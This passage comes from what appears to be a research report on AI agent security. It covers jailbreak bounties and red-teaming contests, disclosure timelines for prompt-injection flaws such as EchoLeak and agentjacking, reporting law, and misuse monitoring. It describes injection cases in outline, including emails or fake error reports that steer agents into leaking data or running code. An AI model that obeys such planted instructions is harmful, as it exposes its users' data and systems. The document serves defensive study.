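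Contestants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have inflated the figures, and 44 is a small sample. An attack that works on many models may also fail when the agent has a different task. But some attacks did work across tasks. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one person, covered 21 scenarios and nine models.

An earlier competition, with $171,800 in prizes, gave similar results. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, a success rate of 3.4%. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reported that 15% to 50% of the attacks also worked on other models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives a success rate of nearly 100% on a benchmark the researchers built from the competition's attacks.

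All these models now have successors, some of which resist attacks better. Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to 16% of the rerun attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attacks still work. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attack-writing model trained against one target also succeeded against others it had not been trained on, including GPT-6-Luna.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026. The largest round began in October with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it targets "production agent harnesses", meaning the software that surrounds a model in a finished product. The results should therefore be a better guide to the agents people use.

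### Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks

Laboratories also run their own bounties. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one that Anthropic held with HackerOne, a company that manages bounty programmes. The bounty tested Anthropic's classifiers, separate models that check users' questions to Claude and Claude's answers. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

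Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for jailbreaks (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, with smaller payments for partial success, and paid out $95,000 in all. Nearly $3,000 of that was for filling in surveys, so participants earned an average of about $20 an hour for the search itself.

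None of the 113 bounty reports contained a universal jailbreak. One seemed to, but it had worked because Anthropic had installed the classifiers incorrectly, so a little text got through after they flagged it. Many of the best results exploited the automatic grading, for example with very long answers that earned points but were of little use.

The classifiers would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter this strict can withstand thousands of hours of attack, but few customers would put up with it. Anthropic later developed a version that refused much less traffic.

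In a later round, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic used eight questions and asked participants how long each jailbreak had taken to develop. When counting attempts, it left out participants whose requests the classifiers rarely blocked, since some might have joined for reasons other than finding jailbreaks. Free access to a model is itself a reason to join a bounty, so the number of sign-ups is a poor measure of how hard anyone has tested the product.

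### What other laboratories pay for

OpenAI launched its first bounty in April 2023 for conventional security flaws. It excluded problems with the models' behaviour because, the company said, these "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (TechRadar, *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). Early payments for 14 flaws averaged $1,287.50 (Fortune, 2023). By March 2025, OpenAI had rewarded 209 reports (eWeek, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, 2025).

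OpenAI changed its position on agents in March 2026, when it began paying for indirect prompt injections that make an agent do something harmful or leak a user's data, if they work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks remain outside this programme, but OpenAI pays for some of them through private programmes with narrower aims. In 2025, for example, it offered to pay for a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on biology and chemistry (OpenAI, *Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025).

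OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all five of its biology questions with one prompt. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward.

Google's AI bug bounty apparently pays for prompt injections that lead to a harmful action or a data leak, but not for those that only change what a model writes. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported in October 2025 that prompt injections and jailbreaks were out of scope. However, OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists injections as eligible if they unlock someone's front door or send a summary of their email to an attacker.

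| Programme | What it pays for | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security, November 2026 | Conventional flaws | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety, March 2026 | Agent hijacking and some other abuse, but not jailbreaks | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks on biology | $50,000 |
| Anthropic classifiers, reported in 2025 | Universal jailbreaks on weapons of mass destruction | $15,000 per report |
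| Google AI, October 2025 | Security flaws, including injections that cause harmful actions or leaks, but not jailbreaks | $20,000 or $30,000, depending on the report |

OpenAI's top reward for a conventional flaw is $172,000, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. That is about 23 times its top reward for hijacking an agent, which is $7,500 according to Quinn, writing for the technology news site Digit. None of the programmes in the table has an open offer for the everyday jailbreaks that people trade on criminal forums, such as those for writing scam emails.

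### What bounties for ordinary software cost

Bounties for web browsers have a longer record. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) examined three years of payments for flaws in Chrome and Firefox in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each. Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox, or $3,000 each. The bounties accounted for 28% of the flaws fixed and announced in Chrome during that time, and 24% of those in Firefox. Each programme cost about as much as employing one security specialist, who would have been very unlikely to find so many.

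The injection competition seems far cheaper, at less than $5 in prizes per successful attack. But most of the 8,648 successful attacks did not exploit separate flaws, and many were probably variations on the same few ideas.

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues found that individual researchers get diminishing returns from a bounty programme because each new flaw is harder for the same person to find. A programme therefore depends on attracting people who look at the product differently. New programmes also draw researchers away from old ones.

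Successes in the competition kept rising roughly in line with attempts, but this doesn't show that contestants kept finding new weaknesses at the same rate. Nobody was repairing the models during the competition, and contestants could score again with a slightly different attack.

Attracting new participants may be getting harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people can now do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. About 15,000 people have joined its chat community, but Fredrikson thinks the number would be falling if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep members interested. The company now offers challenges for beginners. OpenAI instead gives larger bonuses to regular contributors, although its special campaigns for new features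 may attract some newcomers.

### Whether bounties shorten the exposure window

A bounty could shorten the exposure window if it leads someone to find a flaw before criminals do, discourages the finder from selling it to them, or speeds up the repair. There is reasonable evidence that bounties lead people to real flaws, but very little that they reduce sales to criminals or speed up repairs.

If a company fixes a flaw before criminals learn of it, they never get a chance to exploit it. Companies fixed hundreds of flaws found through the browser bounties, and entrants in the injection competition found thousands of working attacks. Nobody seems to have measured how many of these attacks criminals would otherwise have found and used. In the RAND data on secret software exploits, outsiders made only about 6% of the stock public in a typical year, which suggests that two groups can search the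 same software and find different flaws.

The overlap may be larger for attacks on AI, because people often try similar wording. Nine contestants independently contributed to one of the five groups of attacks that worked across several scenarios. They may have known the same published tricks, but criminals know those tricks too.

The main evidence that bounties compete with criminal buyers is a remark by a member of the Exploit forum, who blamed a bounty for the shortage of Claude jailbreaks but may have been making excuses for having nothing to sell.

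Some of the prices make his explanation plausible. A seller with 100 subscribers paying $12.99 a month would need more than three years to take in the $50,000 that OpenAI offers for a universal biology jailbreak. OpenAI's top reward for hijacking an agent equals the price of 50 monthly subscriptions to the injection kits that Proofpoint saw advertised. None of those kits has a confirmed buyer.

Criminals can sometimes pay more than a bounty does. Someone who could empty many companies' accounts through one popular agent might earn far more than $7,500, and no bounty could match every such offer. But a bounty can still attract people who would rather earn money legally, without risking arrest or a buyer who never pays. It will attract fewer established criminals, since OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme for their name and affiliation. A finder could also sell an attack and then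 report it, so the company would still learn of it, but only after criminals had it.

OpenAI now pays more for high-quality reports. According to Pogorelec, the company says that a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate a flaw and develop a fix. This is plausible, but the article gives no repair times from before or after the change. In 2023, OpenAI took an average of two hours to accept or reject a report, which measures the speed of review rather than repair.

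A company can also know about a flaw and leave it unfixed. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a flaw, discovered by a security researcher, that let a web page make xAI's Grok leak a user's chats. xAI had known about the flaw since June 2026, and the attack still worked when the story appeared on 20 August.

### Duplicates and secrecy

Rewards attract duplicates, which take time to sort. The competition's organisers removed exact copies automatically, but the 63 nearly identical attacks remained in the data. Paying for each variant encourages people to reword an old attack instead of looking for a new one. Paying only the first finder, as OpenAI did for its top GPT-5.5 prize, avoids this but gives the second finder little reason to report the flaw. Duplicates do have some value to the company, because if ten people report a flaw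 in a week, a criminal could probably find it too.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem. Participants in OpenAI's biology programme and Gray Swan's private tests sign non-disclosure agreements. Secrecy makes sense while an attack still works, especially if it could help someone make a weapon. But an attack on one company's model often works on its competitors' models, so telling only that company leaves the others exposed.

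The competition's organisers tried to deal with this by sharing more of the data. They gave each laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the complete set to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. The American institute, CAISI, says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its security tests.

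Under these rules, OpenAI would not automatically receive the 44 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, even though each GPT model in the test was vulnerable to at least 44% of them. It would have to find similar attacks in its own share of the data, or rely on a warning from Anthropic or one of the institutes.

The organisers published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. This choice protects customers of the large American laboratories better than people who run agents on Qwen, who can't count on a provider to block the published attacks.

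## How reported flaws reach a fix

A working attack on an agent helps defenders only if someone who can fix the agent hears about it and acts. Bounties pay people to report such attacks. In the few cases with published dates, the fix came between 20 days and several months after the report. In some other cases, the company decided there was nothing to fix.

### One report from start to finish

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. An outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee. If Copilot read that email while answering a question from the employee, it could collect and leak confidential material without the employee clicking on anything.

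Researchers at the AI security company Aim Security spent about three months studying how Copilot worked and found the flaw in January 2025, according to Goldman's (2025) *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. They built a working demonstration and reported the flaw privately to Microsoft. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that Microsoft took five months to fix it, which he considered very long for such a flaw. Part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new kind of problem to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then discovered further problems in May.

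*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Microsoft published an advisory and Aim published its research.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale for software flaws, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). A gap that wide could change which flaws a company fixes first.

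Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. It was in the best position to know, but outsiders can't check the claim. The same problem arises with ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own computers might have kept no record of the theft. Whether a hosted agent has any "known victims" therefore depends partly on how carefully its provider looked.

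### Where reports stall

Some reports get lost before anyone assesses them. On 15 December 2025, the security company Mindgard told the maker of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, about a flaw in the tool's Windows version. Cursor would run a malicious program planted in a project folder as soon as a developer opened the folder. This is an ordinary software flaw in a product that runs agents, because the attack doesn't involve fooling a model.

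The Hacker News (2026) reports that Mindgard waited a month for a proper reply because an automated system had failed to invite it to Cursor's private bounty programme. The programme closed the resubmitted report the next day as out of scope, but reopened it when Mindgard objected. HackerOne, which runs the programme, reproduced the flaw and confirmed on 20 January that it had passed the report on. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April and heard nothing. In February, Cursor published an advisory for a different flaw that another company had reported, so its process worked for some researchers.

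Cursor argues that customers choose which projects to open, so its bounty generally excludes attacks that start with a malicious project. It also offers a restricted mode for untrusted folders, but Mindgard didn't test it. Developers take some risk when they use a stranger's code, but few would expect a program to run just because they opened a folder.

Other companies disagree about the same kind of flaw. Cymulate, another security company, reported it in several AI coding tools. GitHub paid a bounty and then downgraded the report to low severity, Google accepted its report as valid, and OpenAI and Cursor closed theirs. None had released a fix by 4 June 2026. Vendors also responded differently when Pillar Security found ways for coding agents to affect the computer outside the restricted area they run in. Three vendors released patches, while Google downgraded the two findings it received,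 according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

A new report can also be treated as a duplicate of an older one. In April 2026, the security company LayerX reported ClaudeBleed, a flaw that let other browser extensions send commands to Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew about the flaw, according to CyberInsider. It released a partial fix on 6 May, but LayerX soon found a way round it, according to Hackread's *ClaudeBleed Vulnerability Lets Hackers Hijack Claude Chrome Extension to Steal Data*.

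On 21 May, Manifold Security reported that other extensions could still start some of Claude's built-in tasks, including one that reads the user's email. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 under the default setting, which requires the user to approve the task, and 9.6 for users who had switched approval off. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because the earlier ClaudeBleed report already covered the problem and "remains open pending a complete fix".

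Before 9 June, Anthropic marked that earlier report as resolved, but The Hacker News (2026) examined the version released on 7 July and found the flaw still there. Outsiders can't tell whether "resolved" meant that a fix was coming or that Anthropic had decided to accept the remaining risk.

### Deciding how serious a jailbreak is

AI companies have no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic published a draft in the summer of 2026 that covers only jailbreaks useful for cyberattacks. It has five levels, from 0 to 4, and the score depends on four things:

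- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily he could get hold of it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do is automatically rated level 0. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, but today it would be rated level 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

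This is a sensible way to decide what staff should work on first, but a jailbreak can then be rated less serious because a competitor has released a capable model with weaker safeguards. The draft would be little help with much of the forum trade, because Anthropic's cybersecurity filters don't cover scams that involve no malware, and the company doesn't try to stop people from extracting its system prompts, something some forum members boast of doing.

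### Seven cases with dates

The security company Koi found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, known as ShadowPrompt, that let any website inject instructions into the extension. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* gives Koi's dates for the report and the fix.

The other is "agentjacking", which Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes. Sentry collects error reports from software, and many developers let coding agents read them. Tenet, which sells protection for agents, showed that an outsider could get an agent to run his code by submitting a fake report. It counted 2,388 exposed organisations, and more than 100 agents acted on its test reports. Tenet reported the flaw to Sentry on 3 June, and Sentry added a content filter, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake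 error reports*.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Published | Report to fix | Known criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Copilot) | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 90 to 150 days | None, according to Microsoft |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT) | June 2025 | Early August 2025 | OpenAI confirmed the fix in September 2025 | One to two months | None known |
| Program in a project folder (Cursor) | 15 December 2025 | None announced by 15 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Over 212 days, if still unfixed | None reported |
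| ShadowPrompt (Claude for Chrome) | 26 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | After 19 February 2026 | 20 days | None reported |
| ClaudeBleed (Claude for Chrome) | 27 April 2026 | Partly, on 6 May 2026 | After the partial fix | 9 days to the partial fix, over 78 to a full one | None reported |
| Manifold's finding (Claude for Chrome) | 21 May 2026 | Not by 14 July 2026 | July 2026 | Over 54 days | None reported |
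| Agentjacking (Sentry and coding agents) | 3 June 2026 | Filter only | 9 June 2026 | No full fix | None reported |

Seven cases are too few for a meaningful average, and three of them concern the same browser extension. Only three of the seven have a complete fix, and averaging those would leave out the slowest repairs. The Cursor figure is also uncertain, because Mindgard last confirmed the flaw on 30 April, 136 days after reporting it, and hadn't tested newer versions.

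The sample is probably unrepresentative too, because researchers have more reason to write about a spectacular flaw or a badly handled report than about a minor flaw that a company fixed in a week. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) covers four findings from July 2026, but gives a report date only for Manifold's.

A hosted service doesn't guarantee a fast repair. Microsoft controlled every copy of Copilot but still needed at least three months to fix one flaw. An earlier Copilot flaw, which attackers could also exploit with a malicious email, took from February to July 2024 to fix, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

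None of these intervals measures an exposure window, which would start when criminals began circulating the attack. Nobody reports criminals circulating any of the seven attacks, so that date is unknown. If the finder was the only outsider who knew about EchoLeak, its slow repair may have harmed nobody.

### Why few agent flaws have a CVE entry

A CVE entry gives a flaw a shared number and normally names the affected product and versions, which works well for installed software. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, identifies the Cursor flaw in version 3.2.16 for Windows. The entry is dated 17 July, three days after Mindgard went public. MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), the official record, credits Mindgard and seems to have come through the security company VulnCheck rather than Cursor.

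The CVE system works poorly for hosted agents. Microsoft issued an entry for EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, but customers had no update to install, so the entry gave them little to act on. Agentjacking involves both Sentry and other companies' coding agents, so it is unclear which product an entry should name. Retraining a model may only make an attack succeed less often, so there may be no version without the flaw.

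The software around a model can also change too fast for a list of versions to stay current. The Next Web reports that PromptArmor, a security company, tracked 2,517 connectors between chatbots and outside services, and that 931 of them changed within six weeks.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, reviewed eight incidents and found that only one had a CVE entry. Eight is a small sample, but the larger counts also have problems. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for Trend Micro's TrendAI, found 363 agent-related entries between 2018 and 2025 in a search of 330,239 CVE entries, or about one in 900. The number rose from 74 in 2024 to 263 in 2025.

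The entries were sorted using keywords and a language model, with some mistakes. The total for MCP servers is 102 entries, with 95 from 2025 and none from 2024. The other seven must therefore date from 2023 or earlier, but Anthropic didn't introduce MCP until November 2024.

More than 60% of the MCP flaws are conventional ones that let an attacker insert commands or code into a program, so the 363 entries aren't a count of prompt injections. The rise in 2025 may be mostly because companies released many more agent products and more people examined them.

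### Waiting for a fix or publishing first

Publishing a flaw first gives criminals a method while everyone is still vulnerable, which is the usual argument for coordinated disclosure. The argument is especially strong for injections, because the published text may be the whole exploit. Aim waited for Microsoft's complete fix before publishing, but this meant makers of similar assistants heard nothing for months. Gruss told Goldman he hoped the publication would make them "wake up".

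The argument for publishing promptly is that customers can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about, and a company may not hurry to fix a flaw that hasn't been publicized. Mindgard says in *Cursor 0day* that it reported the flaw several times and saw more than 197 new versions come out before it published. Cursor responded publicly the next day, after almost six months of silence. It admitted that it had handled the report badly but did not announce a fix.

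The evidence from ordinary software is better. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

That doesn't settle whether publishing reduces harm. Suppose a secret flaw would take 100 days to fix on average, with the same chance of a fix each day. Publication would cut the average to

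100 ÷ 2.5 = 40 days.

If a flaw takes 100 days to fix when kept secret and 40 days when published, one attack a day under secrecy would produce as many attacks before the fix as 2.5 a day after publication. Publishing therefore reduces the number of attacks only if the daily rate stays below 2.5 times the rate under secrecy. Symantec's older data suggest that the rise can be far larger, although some of those attacks came after a patch was available.

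This calculation leaves out customers who protect themselves once warned, and the way a deadline can hurry a company even if nobody publishes early. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days, and CERT/CC normally gives 45. Under a 90-day limit, Mindgard could have published in mid-March instead of July. Aim would have reached the limit before or around the time Microsoft finished its fix, and would have had to choose between granting an extension and exposing Copilot's customers.

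Deadlines are set on the assumption that a fix is possible. Tenet published six days after telling Sentry about the flaw. It regards the underlying problem as a limitation of the models that nobody can simply patch, so waiting for a complete repair could have meant waiting indefinitely. In such cases a finder can describe the weakness and the available safeguards but keep the text of the working attack private. This gives customers most of the benefit of disclosure and helps criminals less than full publication would.

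### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes. Researchers would report AI flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules when testing. Companies would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. A shared system would pass each report to every company that might be affected.

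A standard reporting form might have saved time at Microsoft, where Aim's report needed a lot of explaining. It wouldn't have settled Cursor's dispute with Mindgard, since both sides understood the flaw. A broader definition of what counts as a flaw would have helped more in that dispute.

Legal protection matters to researchers because testing an agent can break its provider's terms or affect somebody else's computer. Tenet's test code, for example, ran on machines at real companies. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts.

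Shared reporting would help most with attacks that work on several companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. How often they share working attacks isn't public. The forum's brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* divides responsibility for security among model developers, companies that deploy agents, toolmakers, outside services and users. That division is reasonable, but it means a report like Tenet's can reach one company while others need to act.

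Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It is developing its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and has opened a HackerOne programme for reports of jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Someone who finds an attack that works on several companies' agents still has no single place to report it.

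### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It also covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control over a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. A hijacked assistant that leaked one company's email wouldn't qualify.

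New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The deadline won't help with everyday attacks on agents if those attacks don't count as critical safety incidents.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer, because the duty to report depends on whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, however small the damage. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required a manufacturer that learns of active exploitation to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

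The act covers software sold in the EU, along with the remote processing it depends on. Cursor and a browser extension would probably be covered, but an agent that people use only through a website may not be. The act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include many prompt injections, but it is less clear whether jailbreaks count. A researcher's private report doesn't trigger the 24-hour deadline unless the manufacturer also learns that attackers are using the flaw. Based on the published evidence, none of the seven cases would have triggered the deadline.

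### The US order of June 2026

In one case, a reported jailbreak led to government action within days of a model's release. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the export controls of 12 June 2026 barred only foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

The government's letter did not explain its security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic wrote that day that it understood the reason to be one narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, but the company had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order. On 30 June, Anthropic confirmed that the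 order came after the government learned of the Amazon researchers' report.

Anthropic's statements therefore support the view that a reported jailbreak prompted the order, but they can't show how much weight officials gave it or whether officials had other reasons. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government acted. Since Anthropic considered the finding minor, both sides may have agreed on what the jailbreak did and disagreed about whether it needed fixing, much as Mindgard and Cursor did.

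No public source gives the date when Anthropic first heard of the jailbreak, so the time from report to fix is unknown. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The filter also blocks customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

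## Monitoring, account bans and takedowns

A company that relies on outsiders to report attacks misses the ones nobody reports. It can also look for attacks itself in three places.

| Where defenders look | What usually triggers action | What it could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to the model | A filter flags a request, or an account behaves oddly | The time from an exploit's first use on that service to the provider's awareness |
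| Forums and chat channels | Someone posts a method that works when a defender tests it | The time from first circulation to awareness |
| Pages, emails and files that agents read | A scan finds instructions aimed at an AI system | The time a planted attack stays within agents' reach |

Of traffic monitoring, forum monitoring and scans of public pages, only traffic monitoring might let a provider catch a jailbreak that its finder has never shared. Forum monitoring depends on access to the right forum. Someone watching only Reddit would have missed the 2023 family of prompts for the 142 days it took to get there from Discord. Scans of public pages miss private email, which only the mail company or the agent's operator can check. None of the three methods helps in the last part of the exposure window, when a fix exists but some customers haven't installed it.

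### Filters on the model's traffic

Anthropic's investigations start with its detection tools, its enforcement team, outside intelligence partners or public information, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. Staff then work out what the user was doing, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve detection.

Staff can't read everything, so the first check is usually automatic. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a model made by the researchers' employer, Reflection AI. The probe scores the model's internal activity at every token, so it can raise an alarm partway through an answer. In tests, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The researchers had set the threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless but difficult sessions.

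The 93.1% figure is probably too high, because language models labelled the passages and the researchers left a passage unlabelled if the labelling process gave conflicting answers, which removed many of the hardest cases. The researchers also replayed attacks from a Gray Swan exercise and estimated that the probe would cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, though a replay can't show what the attackers would have tried next if the probe had blocked them.

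False alarms limit what a provider can do with a flag. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 sessions are harmful and the probe does as well on whole sessions as on the test passages. It would catch 93 of them and could also flag

99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995 harmless sessions,

or about 54 for each harmful one. Ordinary sessions should set it off less often than the difficult ones in the test. But even at a tenth of that rate, most of the flagged users would have done nothing wrong. A flag is a reasonable basis for refusing a request or looking more closely, but a poor one for banning someone.

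### Blocking variants after a few examples

Catching one jailbreak is of limited use if a reworded copy gets through. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested in *Rapid Response* whether a defender who had seen only a few examples of an attack could also block its variants. They ran six published attack strategies against GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each behind a filter that checked incoming requests. After the defender had seen at least one successful attack of each kind, they aimed to generate 1,000 imitations per strategy with a language model and use them to update the defences.

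Of the five methods they compared, retraining the filter on the imitations worked best. With one example of each attack strategy, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%, and the filter refused few additional harmless requests. About 12% of attacks succeeded against a filter retrained without the imitations, compared with 1.3% against one retrained on the full set.

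These models are now old. The study also counted examples rather than hours, so it doesn't measure an exposure window. The researchers prepared the altered versions themselves, whereas a real attacker would keep rewording until something worked. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested that situation with two attack programs that learn from each failure, and the programs defeated both fixed defences in the test.

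Peng and colleagues add that rapid response suits crimes in which each success does little damage. It could hurt a fraudster who needs thousands of answers, but it comes too late if the first answer is enough to cause serious harm.

In a later study, Piet and colleagues kept a jailbreak detector up to date by retraining it every week on its own labels, which cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%. They assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. Retraining this way also means that the detector will keep missing any attack it mislabels as an ordinary request. To find such attacks, the researchers built a second system that tests whether a suspicious text gets a model to answer other harmful questions. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks overall but caught some unfamiliar ones that the first had missed.

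*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, and 38 in the slowest case. The filter learns only from requests that look unusual. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on two kinds of misinformation written as ordinary text, and it never reacted.

Ming and colleagues provide the best figures from live use. Their own system updates a filter sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs two of them. Sangfor's staff look for new attacks in customer feedback, their own tests, research papers and security forums. When they confirm one, they supply at least 30 examples, and the system generates training data, checks it and retrains the filter. A typical round takes

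2 hours of staff time + 5 generating + 3 checking + 6 training = 16 hours.

Two of the six rounds described in detail took about 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the same work by hand. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the other, an attack in a less widely used language, after the system failed twice. Some of the 15 were new subjects, such as help with gambling, rather than jailbreaks. The system handles only single exchanges, so these results provide little evidence about agents that work through many steps.

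The repair time is counted from when staff are ready to confirm a threat, so it excludes the time the attack circulated before they noticed it. In the hypothetical case of the email assistant, the maker heard of the attack 28 days after the first post. Cutting the repair from 90 hours to 16 would save about three days out of nearly 32. Earlier warning could save much more, and Ming and colleagues say that their pace now depends on how quickly threats surface and new versions pass review.

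Sangfor keeps the staff check partly to prevent anyone from feeding the system false examples, although removing it would save two more hours.

Attackers are also automating their work. Jeannot and colleagues found a cheap service on the Exploit forum that updated its malware disguises every four hours. Anthropic reports that a group of Russian spies had AI agents rebuild their malware whenever a security product detected it. If jailbreak sellers ever work that fast, a 16-hour repair will be slow by comparison.

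### OpenAI's search for attacks on its own browser agent

A provider can also attack its own agent before criminals do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for Atlas, a browser in which an agent can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to write injections, rewarding it when they worked. The attacking model can test an injection in a simulation and revise it based on the agent's response. It also receives the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders.

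In OpenAI's demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email got the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter. After a search found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained the agent to resist them, strengthened other safeguards and gave the new version to every Atlas user. OpenAI says it can use the same process for attacks observed in the wild.

If OpenAI finds and fixes an attack before any criminal knows about it, there is no exposure window. But the company doesn't say when it found or fixed the attacks, or how often they worked before and after the fix. It does say that the search found strategies that its human testers and outside reports had missed. That is encouraging, but if people and programs tend to find different attacks, criminals may find some that OpenAI's program doesn't. *Constitutional Classifiers++* recommends regular testing by people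 because developers who rely on artificial tests may end up with defences that work only on those tests.

OpenAI expects prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, give it narrow tasks and check what it is about to do before confirming.

### What the providers caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the "most notable and novel" ones, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of misuse is.

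The report includes the best evidence so far that criminals have used injection against real companies. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then revealed its credentials, including keys for several providers' models. He used the keys to continue the attack, then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. He wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

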